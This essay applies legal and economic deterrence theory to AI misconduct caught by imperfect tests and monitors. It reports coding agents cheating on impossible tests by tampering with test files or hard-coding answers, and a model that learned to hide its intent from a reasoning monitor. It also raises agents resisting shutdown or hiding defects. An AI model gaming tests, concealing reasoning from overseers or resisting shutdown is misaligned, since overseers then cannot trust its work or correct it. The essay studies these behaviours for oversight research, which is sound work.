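# Deterring AI misconduct when violations are detected through imperfect evaluations

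## What does it mean to deter AI misconduct that is seen only through evaluations?

Deterrence means preventing wrongdoing through the prospect of a loss. Beccaria and Bentham developed early versions of the idea for criminal law in the eighteenth century, and since the late 1960s economists have extended it to tax evasion, pollution and other regulatory offences. Its application to artificial intelligence is recent. An AI system that writes software or searches the web can break rules set by its developer or the law, and the developer can break rules too, for instance by skipping a required safety test. Here, a *violation* is an act by either of them that breaks a rule binding on it. Outsiders usually see only the result of an *evaluation*, meaning any test, monitor or audit that produces evidence about whether a violation occurred. Evaluations are sometimes wrong, and these errors change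 what a threatened penalty can achieve.

### A coding agent and two checks on its work

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs programs until a piece of software works, which usually means that it passes a set of tests. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark built by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, contains tests that no correct program can pass, because either one test expects a wrong answer or two tests expect different answers to the same input. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes the right response as reporting the faulty test. An agent that passes anyway has either tampered with the test file or tailored its code to the fault, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, so the experimenter does not have to judge whether the agent cheated, which is open to dispute in almost every other setting.

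*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave such tasks to three of Anthropic's Claude models, along with unaltered versions that honest code could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of the 90 tasks with one wrong test. The larger Opus 5.5 cheated on 5 of 90, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60. Ghosh then compared several checks on the same 55 cheats and 202 honest passes. A set of fixed rules searched a log of the agent's actions for signs such as edited tests, network use or test values copied into the code, and flagged 27 of the cheats. A language model that read the full record flagged all 55. Each of the two also flagged five honest passes.

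Each of those ten flags responded to something the agent did. The rule-based checks caught real attempts to reach the network. The language model caught attempts to install a software package, and three runs in which the agent altered its code to fit a supposedly sound task that turned out to be defective. Flagging a network attempt is a false alarm if the rule bans only cheating on tests but correct if it also bans network use, so a check's error rate depends on the rule it is used to enforce.

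Suppose that a flag brings a *sanction* (*s*), which is a loss, such as a fine, a restriction or a shutdown, that an enforcer imposes on a party it finds in violation. The *true-positive rate* (*p_H*) is the chance that an examined violation leads to the sanction. Here it is 49% for the rules and, in this sample, 100% for the language model. The *false-positive rate* (*p_B*) is the chance that an examined act that broke no rule leads to the sanction, about 2.5% for both. Enforcers seldom examine everything, so the *audit rate* (π), the share of acts they examine, also matters. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of 18 AI incidents, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two of the cases.

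The enforcer also has to set an *evidence threshold*, the minimum strength of evidence it requires before it imposes the sanction. An enforcer that acts on any suspicion will catch more cheats, but also punish more honest runs, than one that waits for a hard-coded answer in the final file. Courts face the same choice when they set a standard of proof, and they usually require stronger evidence than an engineer would. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties in AI oversight, uses a separate parameter for the chance that a claimant can prove an error to a court's standard, given that the error occurred. The European Union's AI Act makes proof easier by requiring automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months, but no benchmark or certified procedure yet shows how much easier.

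No threshold would remove all of the uncertainty. An evaluator may overlook a harm or attribute it to another cause, and a well-behaved system sometimes makes an honest mistake that looks like misconduct, as *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out.

### When a violation pays

The economic theory of deterrence starts from an essay that Gary Becker published in 1968. As Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, puts it in the reprinted version, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The expected utility of an offence is

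*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*),

where *Y* is the income from the offence, including any psychological income, *f* is the money equivalent of the punishment, *p* is the probability of conviction and *U* converts money into satisfaction. For a party that is neutral towards risk, and so values a gamble at its average outcome, the comparison becomes very simple. With *g* for the gain over keeping the rule, a violation is worthwhile when

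*g* > *p* × *s*.

Deterring a risk-neutral party depends only on the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection, which deters exactly as much as a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. The expected fine is $1,000 in both cases, so the party profits on average only from violations worth more than that.

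Gains from breaking a rule differ from one opportunity to the next, and some will exceed the expected sanction. The *residual violation rate* is the share of these opportunities that parties still take under a given enforcement scheme. Because detection costs money, Becker did not assume that this rate should be zero, and he asked explicitly in the essay how many offences a society should permit.

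Becker's condition leaves out the honest runs that the check flagged. A party that keeps the rules also runs some risk of the sanction, and the threat can work only through the extra risk that a violation adds. With errors of both kinds, a violation is worthwhile when

*g* > π × (*p_H* − *p_B*) × *s*.

The difference in brackets is the *detection gap* (Δ*p*). Polinsky and Shavell state an equivalent condition, and they credit the economist Ivan Png with the point that missed violations and false alarms both weaken deterrence. False alarms do so by making good conduct less worthwhile.

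In the table, every flag brings the sanction and the enforcer examines one act in five. The first two checks use the rates that Ghosh measured. The third is invented, and it catches as many cheats as the fixed rules but flags 40% of honest runs.

| Check | Violations flagged | Honest runs flagged | Detection gap | Sanction needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 100% | 2.5% | 97.5 points | 5.1 |
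| Fixed rules | 49% | 2.5% | 46.6 points | 10.7 |
| Invented check | 49% | 40% | 9.1 points | 55 |

Under Becker's simpler condition, which includes only the chance of catching a violator, the required sanction would be about ten times the gain in both of the last two rows. That is far too small for the invented check. A check that flagged honest and dishonest runs equally often would not deter anyone, however large the sanction.

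False alarms also cause *chilling*, the loss of useful, lawful conduct because of the risk of a mistaken sanction. For example, an agent might stop installing legitimate packages, or a company might abandon a harmless product. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that screens applicants, some of whom game the screening. It finds that once audits are frequent enough to keep the gamers out, additional audits only flag honest applicants. If audits become more frequent still, qualified applicants stop applying.

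Punishing minor violations severely weakens *marginal deterrence*, the incentive for someone who will break a rule anyway to choose the lesser violation. If the penalty for hard-coding a single answer is permanent shutdown, an AI that has done so faces no greater penalty for then wiping the logs.

### Who has something to lose

All of this assumes a party with something to gain (*g*) and something to lose (*s*). A company fits this assumption easily. Its gain may be only a saving. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) counts the cost of a precaution not taken as a gain from the harmful act, and a skipped safety test is such a precaution. A developer may also gain time against competitors. It can lose money to a fine, customers to a restriction, and a whole line of revenue if a regulator takes its product off the market.

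The AI system is the harder case. It gains a passing score in the coding task, but what it loses is less clear. Lemieux and Abouzeid find that in their incidents the developer, its partners and the victims bore losses, but the system bore none. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement would deter them. Many systems also do not persist from one task to the next. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes that a call to a language model often keeps no memory unless developers build the continuity around it.

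Developers could try to give an agent the stake it lacks, but both works advise against it. An agent that cared about its own money might serve itself at its user's expense, and one that cared about its own continuation would have a reason to resist shutdown or hide its defects.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that sanctions can deter an AI agent even if it does not care about money. Almost any goal takes resources, above all computing power, so a sanction that removes resources obstructs the agent's goal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise holds that AIs with property have something to lose, and suggests bank accounts that deactivate when they run out of money. *How to Count AIs* also gives a reason to sanction the agent even when a human is behind it. If an employee commits a violent crime, holding only the employer liable leaves out the person who knew of the plan and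 could have dropped it without losing anything. Like the employer, the humans behind an AI agent often cannot foresee or watch every decision.

That is a good argument that such sanctions would be useful if they worked, but a weaker one that they would work. To work, they need an agent with lasting goals and resources of its own, and a coding agent that someone starts for one task and then discards has neither. It is also not obvious which of an agent's many copies to sanction.

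Fining the person or firm an AI agent acts for can deter the agent indirectly. *Law-Following AI* (2025) describes "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principal and willing to break the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. Such an agent would still avoid many violations, because it would count a fine on its principal as a loss. Becker's condition therefore applies to the agent, using the principal's gains and losses. Polinsky and Shavell reach a matching conclusion about human employees. They argue that when an employee cannot pay all of a fine, the employer and employee together escape part of it, so the employer should bear that part. An AI system without assets can pay none of the fine, so by the same reasoning its principal should bear all of it. But a henchman obeys the law only while doing so serves its principal's interests, so *Law-Following AI* prefers that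 designers build agents that refuse to break the law.

### Stopping and correcting are different from deterring

A developer that discovers its agent cheating will probably respond with something other than a threat, such as taking away the agent's access to the test files or switching it off. This is *incapacitation*, which prevents further violations by removing the ability to commit them, so it works even on a party that is indifferent to every penalty. Becker observed that a move from fines to prison would reduce offences for a time simply because prisoners cannot commit them, and Polinsky and Shavell add the examples of a driver who loses a licence and a business that loses its right to operate. A deterrent penalty generally has to be larger when detection is less likely, but the case for incapacitating a party that the enforcer has already caught depends on the harm it would otherwise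 do and the cost of holding it back, not on the probability of catching it.

The developer may instead correct the model, retraining it so that it no longer tends to cheat. Lemieux and Abouzeid trace correction to a tradition in criminology that sought to reform offenders rather than punish them, and they place the duty to correct an AI system on those who control its conditions, chiefly the developer. Correction can go wrong when it targets evidence of misconduct instead of the misconduct itself. In an experiment they cite, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized a model for bad intentions visible in its written reasoning, and the model learned to hide its intent and kept misbehaving.

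One measure can serve several of these purposes. When a regulator forces a model off the market, it incapacitates that model, costs the developer revenue and perhaps deters other developers, but it does not correct anything. A fall in violations after a shutdown is therefore poor evidence of deterrence. Better evidence would be a fall in violations among parties that were still free to commit them.

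### Two senses of responding to incentives

Retraining blurs the line between correction and deterrence, since it works through penalties of a kind. During training, an algorithm scores what the model does and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that low-scoring behaviour becomes rarer. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's reasoning here. Their agent weighs the gain from a persuasive but wrong answer against the chance of review and the penalty, and the penalty takes the form of an update to the weights. They are careful about the word "incentivized". It means only that the training signal locally makes a behaviour more probable, and it implies no conscious reasoning about rewards. (Their set-up is a form of *inspection game*, a model in which one party chooses whether to violate and another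 whether to pay for an inspection.)

In the other sense, an agent has information about a rule and a penalty while it works, and it chooses differently because of them. *How to Count AIs* relies on this sense when it argues that a legal penalty can change the behavior of an agent that was never trained on it. The penalty has to bear on the agent's goals, and the agent has to learn of it during operation.

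The two senses require different things of an evaluation. An agent that reasons about consequences responds to the perceived chance and size of the sanction, as Polinsky and Shavell say of human offenders. An accurate monitor deters nothing if the agent has no information about it, though a false announcement of monitoring might deter a good deal. In training, the effect depends on which acts the grader actually penalized, not on what was announced. A cheat that the grader misses earns a reward, so training makes it more likely. An honest act that the grader flags becomes less likely, and this chilling effect is built into the model's weights. The objection that AI systems do not care about money does not apply here either, because a lower score changes the model whether or not it cares about anything.

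It is hard to tell from behaviour which sense of deterrence applies. Lemieux and Abouzeid find no case in their incident record of classical deterrence, which requires anticipating a sanction. When Ghosh added a sentence to Sonnet's instructions saying that an AI reviewer would read the session to check for cheating, cheats on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 8. A different sentence, which told the model not to special-case tests and mentioned no observer, reduced them to 1. Neither sentence threatened a penalty, and Ghosh concludes that the data cannot separate the effect of expecting detection from the effect of being reminded of the rule.

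## How do detection accuracy and the evidence threshold set the rate of violations?

In the model so far, a party breaks a rule when its gain *g* exceeds π × Δ*p* × *s*, the extra sanction that a violation brings on average. A change in detection therefore alters a single party's choice only if it moves this product past *g*. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* gives the example of a rejected applicant who can qualify honestly by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or can invent some assets at a cost of 0.2 and lose 2 if caught. If the chance of detection is 5%, faking costs 0.3 on average and the applicant fakes. If it is 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average and the applicant earns the credential. The applicant's choice changes at 20%.

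A population responds more gradually, because gains differ. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of opportunities whose gain is *x* or less. Parties pass up the opportunities that are worth no more than the expected extra sanction and take the rest, so

residual violation rate = 1 − *F*(π × Δ*p* × *s*).

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) derives the same kind of formula for the crime rate in a group of people. In that formula, the accuracy of the evidence affects the crime rate only through the detection gap. A test that catches 60% of violations and flags 10% of compliant acts therefore leaves as many violations as one that catches 90% and flags 40%, because the gap is 50 percentage points in both cases. The function *F* can take any shape, so it can include parties that would never break the rule and parties that would break it whatever the sanction. No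 sanction can bring the violation rate below the share of opportunities that fall to parties that would always break the rule.

### Where the threshold deters most

An enforcer can change the detection gap without improving the test, by changing the evidence threshold. Suppose that the test gives every examined act a score, with high scores more typical of violations, and that the enforcer sanctions any score above a threshold *T*. Now lower *T* a little. The enforcer begins to sanction acts whose scores fall in a thin slice just below the old threshold. Some of them are violations, which raises *p_H*, and some are compliant acts, which raises *p_B*. The gap widens if a violation is more likely than a compliant act to score in that slice, and it narrows if a violation is less likely to. Lowering the threshold therefore helps until it reaches the score that is equally likely either way. With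 *f_H*(*T*) and *f_B*(*T*) for the probability densities of that score under violation and compliance, the gap is widest where

*f_H*(*T*) / *f_B*(*T*) = 1.

This quotient is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) restates various legal rules in terms of this ratio, so that a party is liable when the ratio exceeds a set value.

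Lando (2002), in *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, argues that a court that wants to deter should punish only when the evidence is more likely to arise from an offence than from lawful conduct, meaning that the ratio of the two likelihoods exceeds one. Punishing on such evidence raises the expected punishment for offending more than the expected punishment for obeying the law. Punishing on evidence that is more likely to arise from lawful conduct does the reverse. The court should also impose the full sanction each time, since Lando finds no reason to scale it to the weight of the evidence when only deterrence matters.

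Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* reaches the same threshold through the trade-off between false positives and missed violations. At the best threshold, requiring slightly less evidence would raise the true positive and false positive rates by the same amount. This condition does not depend on the harm a violation does or on the distribution of gains. An enforcer that cared only about deterrence would therefore demand no more evidence for sabotage than for a hard-coded test answer. This strange conclusion holds only if false positives do no harm beyond weakening deterrence. In Kaplow's fuller model, they also discourage lawful conduct, and the best thresholds are very different.

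The result has two other conditions. Kaplow assumes that the sanction is too small to deter more than it should. Where it does deter too much, Lando advises keeping the same standard of proof and spending less on monitoring. Lando also assumes that sanctions cause no net loss to society, as when a fine merely moves money from one party to another. If sanctions do cause a loss, or if people dislike risk, the standard should be somewhat stricter, because punishing on evidence that barely favours guilt adds almost no deterrence but still causes the full loss.

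### A worked example

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for compliant acts and on 2 for violations. The enforcer examines half of all acts (π = 0.5), and the sanction is 1.5. Gains from violating are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so without enforcement parties would take every opportunity to violate. These values are invented.

The two bell curves cross at a score of 1, halfway between their centres. With the threshold there, the enforcer sanctions 84.1% of the violations it examines and 15.9% of the compliant acts, which makes the detection gap 0.683. The expected extra sanction is 0.5 × 0.683 × 1.5, or 0.512. About 49% of opportunities are worth more than that, so parties take them.

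| Test | Threshold | *p_H* | *p_B* | Δ*p* | Residual violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres at 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.477 | 64% |
| Centres at 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.683 | 49% |
| Centres at 0 and 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.477 | 64% |
| Weaker test, centres at 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.309 | 0.383 | 71% |

Raising the threshold to 2 almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets half of the examined violations escape and raises the violation rate to 64%. A score of 2 is about seven times as likely under violation as under compliance, so an enforcer that ignores everything below it discards a lot of good evidence. A threshold of 0 does just as badly. It catches nearly every examined violation, but it also flags half of the compliant acts, so good conduct loses most of its advantage. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 therefore increases violations even though it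 makes punishment more certain for violators.

With the weaker test, in which violations score only one standard deviation higher, 71% of opportunities are still taken even at the best threshold. To lower that to 49% with the same test, the enforcer would have to raise the sanction from 1.5 to about 2.7 or examine 89% of acts instead of half. Even a test that never erred would leave 25% of opportunities taken, because examining only half of acts would make the expected sanction 0.75, and some gains exceed that.

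*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* finds that when parties differ in how much they lose if caught, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them. Remaining violations therefore don't by themselves show that enforcement has failed.

How much a better test reduces violations depends heavily on the shape of *F*. With evenly spread gains, each 0.1 added to the detection gap lowers the violation rate by 7.5 percentage points. If most gains were just above 0.512, a slightly better test would prevent nearly all of those violations, but if most were ten times the sanction, it would prevent none of them. Applying the formula to AI developers requires guessing where their gains lie, so the percentages in the table are no more reliable than that guess.

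### Evidence and suspicion

A threshold at a likelihood ratio of one sounds like the rule that a court should find against a party who is more likely guilty than not. It is a different rule. Lando and Kaplow agree on this, though they disagree about names: Lando calls the likelihood-ratio rule "preponderance of the evidence", while Kaplow keeps that term for the rule about the probability of guilt. That probability depends on the evidence and also on how common violations were to begin with:

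odds of guilt = likelihood ratio × prior odds of guilt.

Ghosh's coding experiment shows how much the two rules can differ. A flag from the fixed rules has a likelihood ratio of about 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated often enough on tasks with one wrong test that a flag means a 94% probability that it cheated. Claude Haiku 5.5 cheated much less often, so if the check is equally accurate for both models, the same flag means only a 41% probability. An enforcer that required guilt to be more likely than not would sanction Sonnet but not Haiku on the same evidence. Haiku's cheats would go unpunished unless a stronger check caught them.

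Lando imagines a society with two subcultures. In A hardly anyone considers theft, and in B almost everyone steals when it pays. The police arrest one person from each, with the same evidence against both. A court concerned with deterrence should reach the same verdict in both cases, although the person from A is much more likely to be innocent. Jung and colleagues explain that people can control the evidence their own acts are likely to produce, but not their group membership. So although group membership may help indicate who offended, a court that uses it only distorts the incentive to obey.

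Under this rule, the enforcer will knowingly punish some people who are probably innocent. If it deterred everyone, it would know that every party it sanctioned had kept the rules, but it would have to keep sanctioning them because deterrence would vanish if it stopped. Lando's argument is based only on efficiency, not fairness. It also requires the enforcer to commit to its rule in advance, and a real court or regulator would find that commitment very hard to keep.

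Punishing people based on suspicion can undermine deterrence, as Chen and Sigstad (2022) show in *Machine Learning and Deterrence* for courts that rely on algorithms. Suppose an algorithm estimates the probability of guilt perfectly from everything on file. Punishing when that probability is high enough is the best way to avoid mistakes, whatever weight one gives to convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, but it can completely fail to deter crime. The file contains *evidence*, which the choice to offend can affect, and *fixed characteristics*, which would be the same either way. If nobody with one fixed characteristic ever offends and everybody with another does, the court never punishes the first group and always punishes the second, regardless of the evidence, so neither group has a reason to obey. In the extreme case where fixed characteristics reveal exactly how much each person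 stands to gain, everyone commits the crime in the only equilibrium.

This problem is hard to see in the worked example, because violations there are about as common as compliance and the two rules nearly coincide. If gains instead range evenly from 0 to 0.6, parties take only 15% of opportunities to violate when the threshold is 1. Because violations are now rare, a court that required guilt to be more likely than not would demand stronger evidence. Violations would then rise, and the court would accept somewhat weaker evidence. The process settles at a threshold of about 1.57 and a violation rate of 24%. Chen and Sigstad show that in other cases it need not settle near the low rate, and can continue until everyone violates.

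Training the algorithm on evidence alone is not enough, because its predictions would still depend on the overall crime rate. Chen and Sigstad instead divide the odds of guilt given the evidence by the odds of guilt in the whole population, which gives the likelihood ratio. In practice, it is hard to separate the evidence in a case file from the other information, because whether an item counts as evidence is a causal question that an algorithm trained on past cases cannot answer. Deleting the obvious fixed characteristics does not work well either, because the algorithm can often infer them from other data, such as skin colour from a neighbourhood. Chen and Sigstad prefer to keep all the data and divide by the odds of guilt among people with the same known characteristics. This works only if those characteristics capture whatever makes some people more likely to offend.

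For a coding agent, an edit to the test file is evidence. The model's name, its developer and its record on earlier tasks are fixed characteristics, among which Lando explicitly includes a defendant's past offences. A monitor that reports one overall probability of misconduct combines both kinds of information. Even without being given the model's name, it might infer which model wrote the code from its style.

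Jung and colleagues show that when every group produces the same kind of evidence, using the same evidence threshold for all of them minimizes crime and equalizes their error rates, even if police who simply want successful searches decide whom to inspect. But if one group's evidence is noisier, as it might be for an AI model that leaves sparse logs, the best threshold can differ between groups, and forcing error rates to be equal may increase violations. Chen and Sigstad, who want to deter with as little punishment as possible, find that the ideal rule would require less evidence to punish types with more to gain from violations. Because such discrimination may be unfair, they also consider a rule that ignores type.

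Legal systems seem to differ in how much deterrence they give up to avoid mistakes. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard of proof may well provide the strongest incentives for good behaviour, but that it does not minimize expected error, contrary to what legal scholars usually claim. It interprets the higher standard in civil-law countries as a compromise between providing incentives and avoiding error for its own sake.

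### When an inquiry begins only after harm

False positives weaken deterrence only if good behavior can itself be mistaken for a violation. This can happen in speed checks, random audits and routine monitoring of an agent's logs, because they examine compliant conduct too. Lando points out that murder is different, because if a potential murderer decides against it, there is no killing to investigate and so no chance of being wrongly convicted of it. They might still be blamed for someone else's crime, but that risk is the same whether or not they kill.

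In such cases *p_B* drops out, and a violation is worth committing when *g* > π × *p_H* × *s*, where π is now the chance that the harm leads to an inquiry. With the numbers of the worked example, the share of opportunities taken is 62.5% at a threshold of 2, 37% at a threshold of 1, and 27% at a threshold of 0. Lowering the threshold now always increases deterrence, so any reason to demand strong evidence must be something other than deterrence, such as fairness or the drawbacks of punishing.

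The distinction matters for AI because misconduct is detected in both ways. A benchmark for cheating examines honest runs as well as dishonest ones, and false positives count against it. An inquiry into a deleted database starts only after the deletion, so an agent that deletes nothing does not trigger one.

Lando's exception depends on a second punishment hurting as much as the first. Fines roughly meet this condition, but permanent shutdown does not, because a system that will be shut down for another system's violation can't be punished further for its own. The exception also fails if someone else might have done the same thing anyway. That possibility is realistic when many copies of one agent work on the same codebase and any of them might have deleted the database, though Lando dismisses it as contrived for a murder in a dark alley.

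### A laboratory test of the two errors

In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) tested with students in Milan whether failing to punish the guilty and punishing the innocent both weaken deterrence. Each player started with €10 and could steal €10 from another player, and the fine was also €10. When all thieves and only thieves were fined, 29% of players stole. The theft rate was 81% when half of the thieves escaped the fine, and 87% when every thief was fined but so were half of the honest players. With both error rates at 25%, it was 77%. The detection gap, which is the difference between a thief's and an honest player's probability of being fined, was 0.5 in all three conditions with errors, and the theft rates were correspondingly close.

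The two errors did not have identical effects, and a second experiment with 144 new participants found a larger difference. In that experiment, 75% stole when half of the thieves escaped punishment, and 92% stole when half of the honest players were fined by mistake. Risk aversion can explain this. For someone who starts with €10, a mistaken fine takes away their last €10, while escaping punishment adds a second €10, and most people value the last €10 more. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this explanation by changing the starting sums so that the money at stake was worth about as much to players under either error. The difference then disappeared, so the players did not seem to have a special aversion to unjust punishment.

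The model predicts the direction of these results well but overestimates how often people steal. In all three conditions with errors, stealing could not leave a player worse off on average or with worse odds of any outcome, so the model predicts that everyone would steal. But between 13% and 23% of choices in the first experiment were honest. Some people follow a rule without an incentive, and the formula can account for them only if their gain from breaking it is set at zero or less.

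### Certainty and severity

The formula multiplies the audit rate, the detection gap and the sanction together, so halving the audit rate while doubling the sanction leaves the violation rate unchanged. Inspections cost money, whereas a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one. Polinsky and Shavell therefore conclude that, for risk-neutral parties, fines should be as large as possible and inspections correspondingly rare, even when some findings are mistaken. The argument is much weaker if parties are risk-averse, because those who follow the rules also risk a mistaken fine, and they usually far outnumber violators.

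*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* finds that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection. A planner who counts that harm, and thinks it grows faster than the penalty, prefers more detection and milder penalties. In the simplest version of the model, the planner's best response to higher gains from cheating is to increase detection and leave the penalty unchanged.

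Evidence on human offenders does not support a one-for-one trade. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reviewed studies of police, prison and capital punishment. Increases in police presence consistently deterred crime, while lengthening prison sentences that were already long had at most a modest effect. A later chapter by Nagin, also titled *Deterrence*, singles out five studies of the threat of prison:

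- A randomized trial on unpaid court fines found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.
- California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence, reduced arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes. The cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
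- Offending in Florida did not fall noticeably at the age of 18, when adult penalties begin.
- Young men in a national survey thought jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points more likely once they came under the adult courts, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less.

Nagin interprets these results as diminishing returns, where lengthening a sentence deters crime but has little added effect once the sentence is already long. This is easy to explain if the tenth year in prison weighs less on a person than the first, so that doubling the sentence less than doubles the loss. The formula trades off the probability of a sanction against the loss it causes, and years in prison are a poor measure of that loss.

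Other reviews give the same ranking. NSI (2025), a research firm, reports that the likelihood of punishment matters most, its speed next and its severity least. The formula leaves out speed, and Nagin notes that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because anyone would rather pay a fine later but might sensibly want to get a prison term over with. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that the vast majority of research overlooks how certainty, severity and speed interact. The formula does include the interaction between certainty and severity, since a severe sanction deters nobody if there is no chance of detection.

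"Certainty" also needs careful definition when evaluations make mistakes. Nagin breaks it into a chain of probabilities, first of apprehension and then of conviction given apprehension, and warns that equal changes at different links may not deter equally. In the worked example, examining 10% more acts raises the expected extra sanction by 10%, while a better test that raised *p_H* by 10% without more false alarms would raise it by 12%. Lowering the threshold can make punishment more certain but weaken deterrence, as happened in the move from 1 to 0. The finding about police presence therefore supports more inspections but not accepting weaker proof.

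Nagin's explanation for why certainty deters so strongly is partly social. A person who is arrested can lose friends, family approval and a job, whatever the sentence, and those losses may far exceed the legal penalty. An AI company faces a similar risk, since customers may leave when they hear that an audit found a violation, well before any regulator sets a fine. It is much less clear what an AI system would lose merely by being caught, so the human evidence is a better guide to deterring developers than to deterring their models.

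## How strong should the evidence be when honest conduct can also be punished?

The threshold that maximizes the detection gap is best only if mistaken sanctions do no harm beyond weakening deterrence, but they often discourage useful conduct too. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) gives the examples of a firm that avoids promotional pricing because it can look like an illegal attempt to ruin competitors, and of doctors who turn away high-risk patients for fear of a mistaken malpractice verdict. Neither the firm nor the doctors were considering a violation, so society loses the lower prices and the medical care without preventing any misconduct.

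### A model with harmful and useful acts

Kaplow models this by giving parties different opportunities. Some can do something harmful that benefits them, while others can do something useful that an enforcer might mistake for the harmful act. Anyone can also do nothing, which carries no risk of a sanction. A party takes a harmful opportunity if its gain exceeds π × *p_H* × *s*, and a useful one if its value exceeds π × *p_B* × *s*.

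If the enforcer lowers the evidence threshold slightly, some parties give up harmful acts and others give up useful ones. At the best threshold the benefit of the first change equals the cost of the second:

*m_H* × (*h* − *g₀*) = γ × *r* × *m_B* × *v₀*.

- *m_H* is the density of harmful opportunities at the margin, which determines how many parties give up a harmful act when the expected sanction for it rises a little.
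- *h* − *g₀* is what society gains from each of them. It avoids the harm *h*, but the party loses its gain, which at the margin is *g₀* = π × *p_H* × *s*.
- γ is the number of useful opportunities for each harmful one.
- *r* is the rise in the false-positive rate for each unit rise in the true-positive rate.
- *m_B* is the density of useful opportunities at the margin.
- *v₀* = π × *p_B* × *s* is the value of a useful act at the margin. Nothing offsets its loss, because the act did no harm.

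Since *r* is the inverse of the likelihood ratio at the threshold, the condition can also be written as

likelihood ratio at the threshold = γ × *m_B* × *v₀* / (*m_H* × (*h* − *g₀*)).

When only deterrence matters, the right-hand side is 1 because both kinds of error affect the same decision, whether to violate, so the harm and the number of parties at the margin cancel out. Here the errors affect different decisions, so these factors don't cancel. The evidence needed to punish is therefore weaker when violations are more harmful and stronger when useful opportunities are more numerous.

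The table applies this to the earlier test, whose scores centre on 0 for lawful acts and on 2 for violations. The enforcer again examines half of all acts and imposes a sanction of 1.5. The gains from harmful acts and the values of useful ones are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. All these numbers are invented.

| Harm per violation | Useful opportunities per harmful one | Benefit of a useful act to others | Best threshold | Harmful opportunities taken | Useful opportunities lost |
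|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 0 | 1.4 | 45% | 6% |
| 20 | 49 | 0 | 0.6 | 32% | 19% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 28% | 30% |
| 2 | 49 | 1 | 2.7 | 81% | 0.3% |

The threshold that maximizes the detection gap is 1 in every row, which is too lax in two cases and too strict in the other two. It can be too strict because in this model a party that refrains from harm does nothing, and the enforcer cannot mistake inaction for a violation.

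The last row adds a benefit to people other than the party that acts. Kaplow's model leaves this out, though Kaplow notes that it would be easy to include. Including it makes a large difference. Without outside benefits, mistaken sanctions deter only useful acts that were barely worth doing, because a party will still act if it values the act at much more than the expected mistaken sanction. But a party that ignores what others gain may also give up acts that are very valuable to them.

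### What courts require instead

Civil courts in the United States usually require a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that the defendant is more likely liable than not. Criminal courts require *proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, which some writers put at a probability of 90% or 95%. The intermediate standard, *clear and convincing evidence*, is sometimes put at 75%.

All three standards are based on the probability of guilt, which depends on how common violations are but not on how much harm they do. The best threshold depends on that harm and on how many parties are close to changing their minds. Kaplow concludes that a court using any of these standards would reach the best threshold only by chance.

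A hypothetical coding agent has a chance to violate in 2% of its runs. When it declines a chance, it finishes the task honestly and the enforcer may still flag the run, so the violation rates are the same as in the earlier worked example. At a threshold of 1, the agent takes 49% of its chances. Violations still make up less than 1% of all runs, and only about 5% of flagged runs are violations. At a threshold of 3, about 68% of flagged runs are violations, but the check catches only 16% of the violations it examines, and the agent takes 88% of its chances. This threshold is roughly the preponderance standard, because a run that scores exactly 3 is about as likely to be a violation as not. Requiring a 95% probability of violation at the threshold would mean setting it at about 4.4, a score that fewer than 1% of violations reach.

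Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, finds little reasoning behind the legal standards. In *Addington v. Texas*, the US Supreme Court justified the civil standard by saying that society has "a minimal concern with the outcome" of private suits. The usual argument for the criminal standard is that high stakes make false convictions especially bad. Kaplow answers that high stakes also make false acquittals worse, and that if both harms grow by the same factor, the balance between them does not change. Doctors weigh what surgery does for the sick against what it does to the healthy, rather than operating whenever a disease is more likely than not, so how likely the disease must be varies from one operation to another. Kaplow concludes that the usual arguments cannot settle whether existing standards are too high or too low, and he does not argue for either view.

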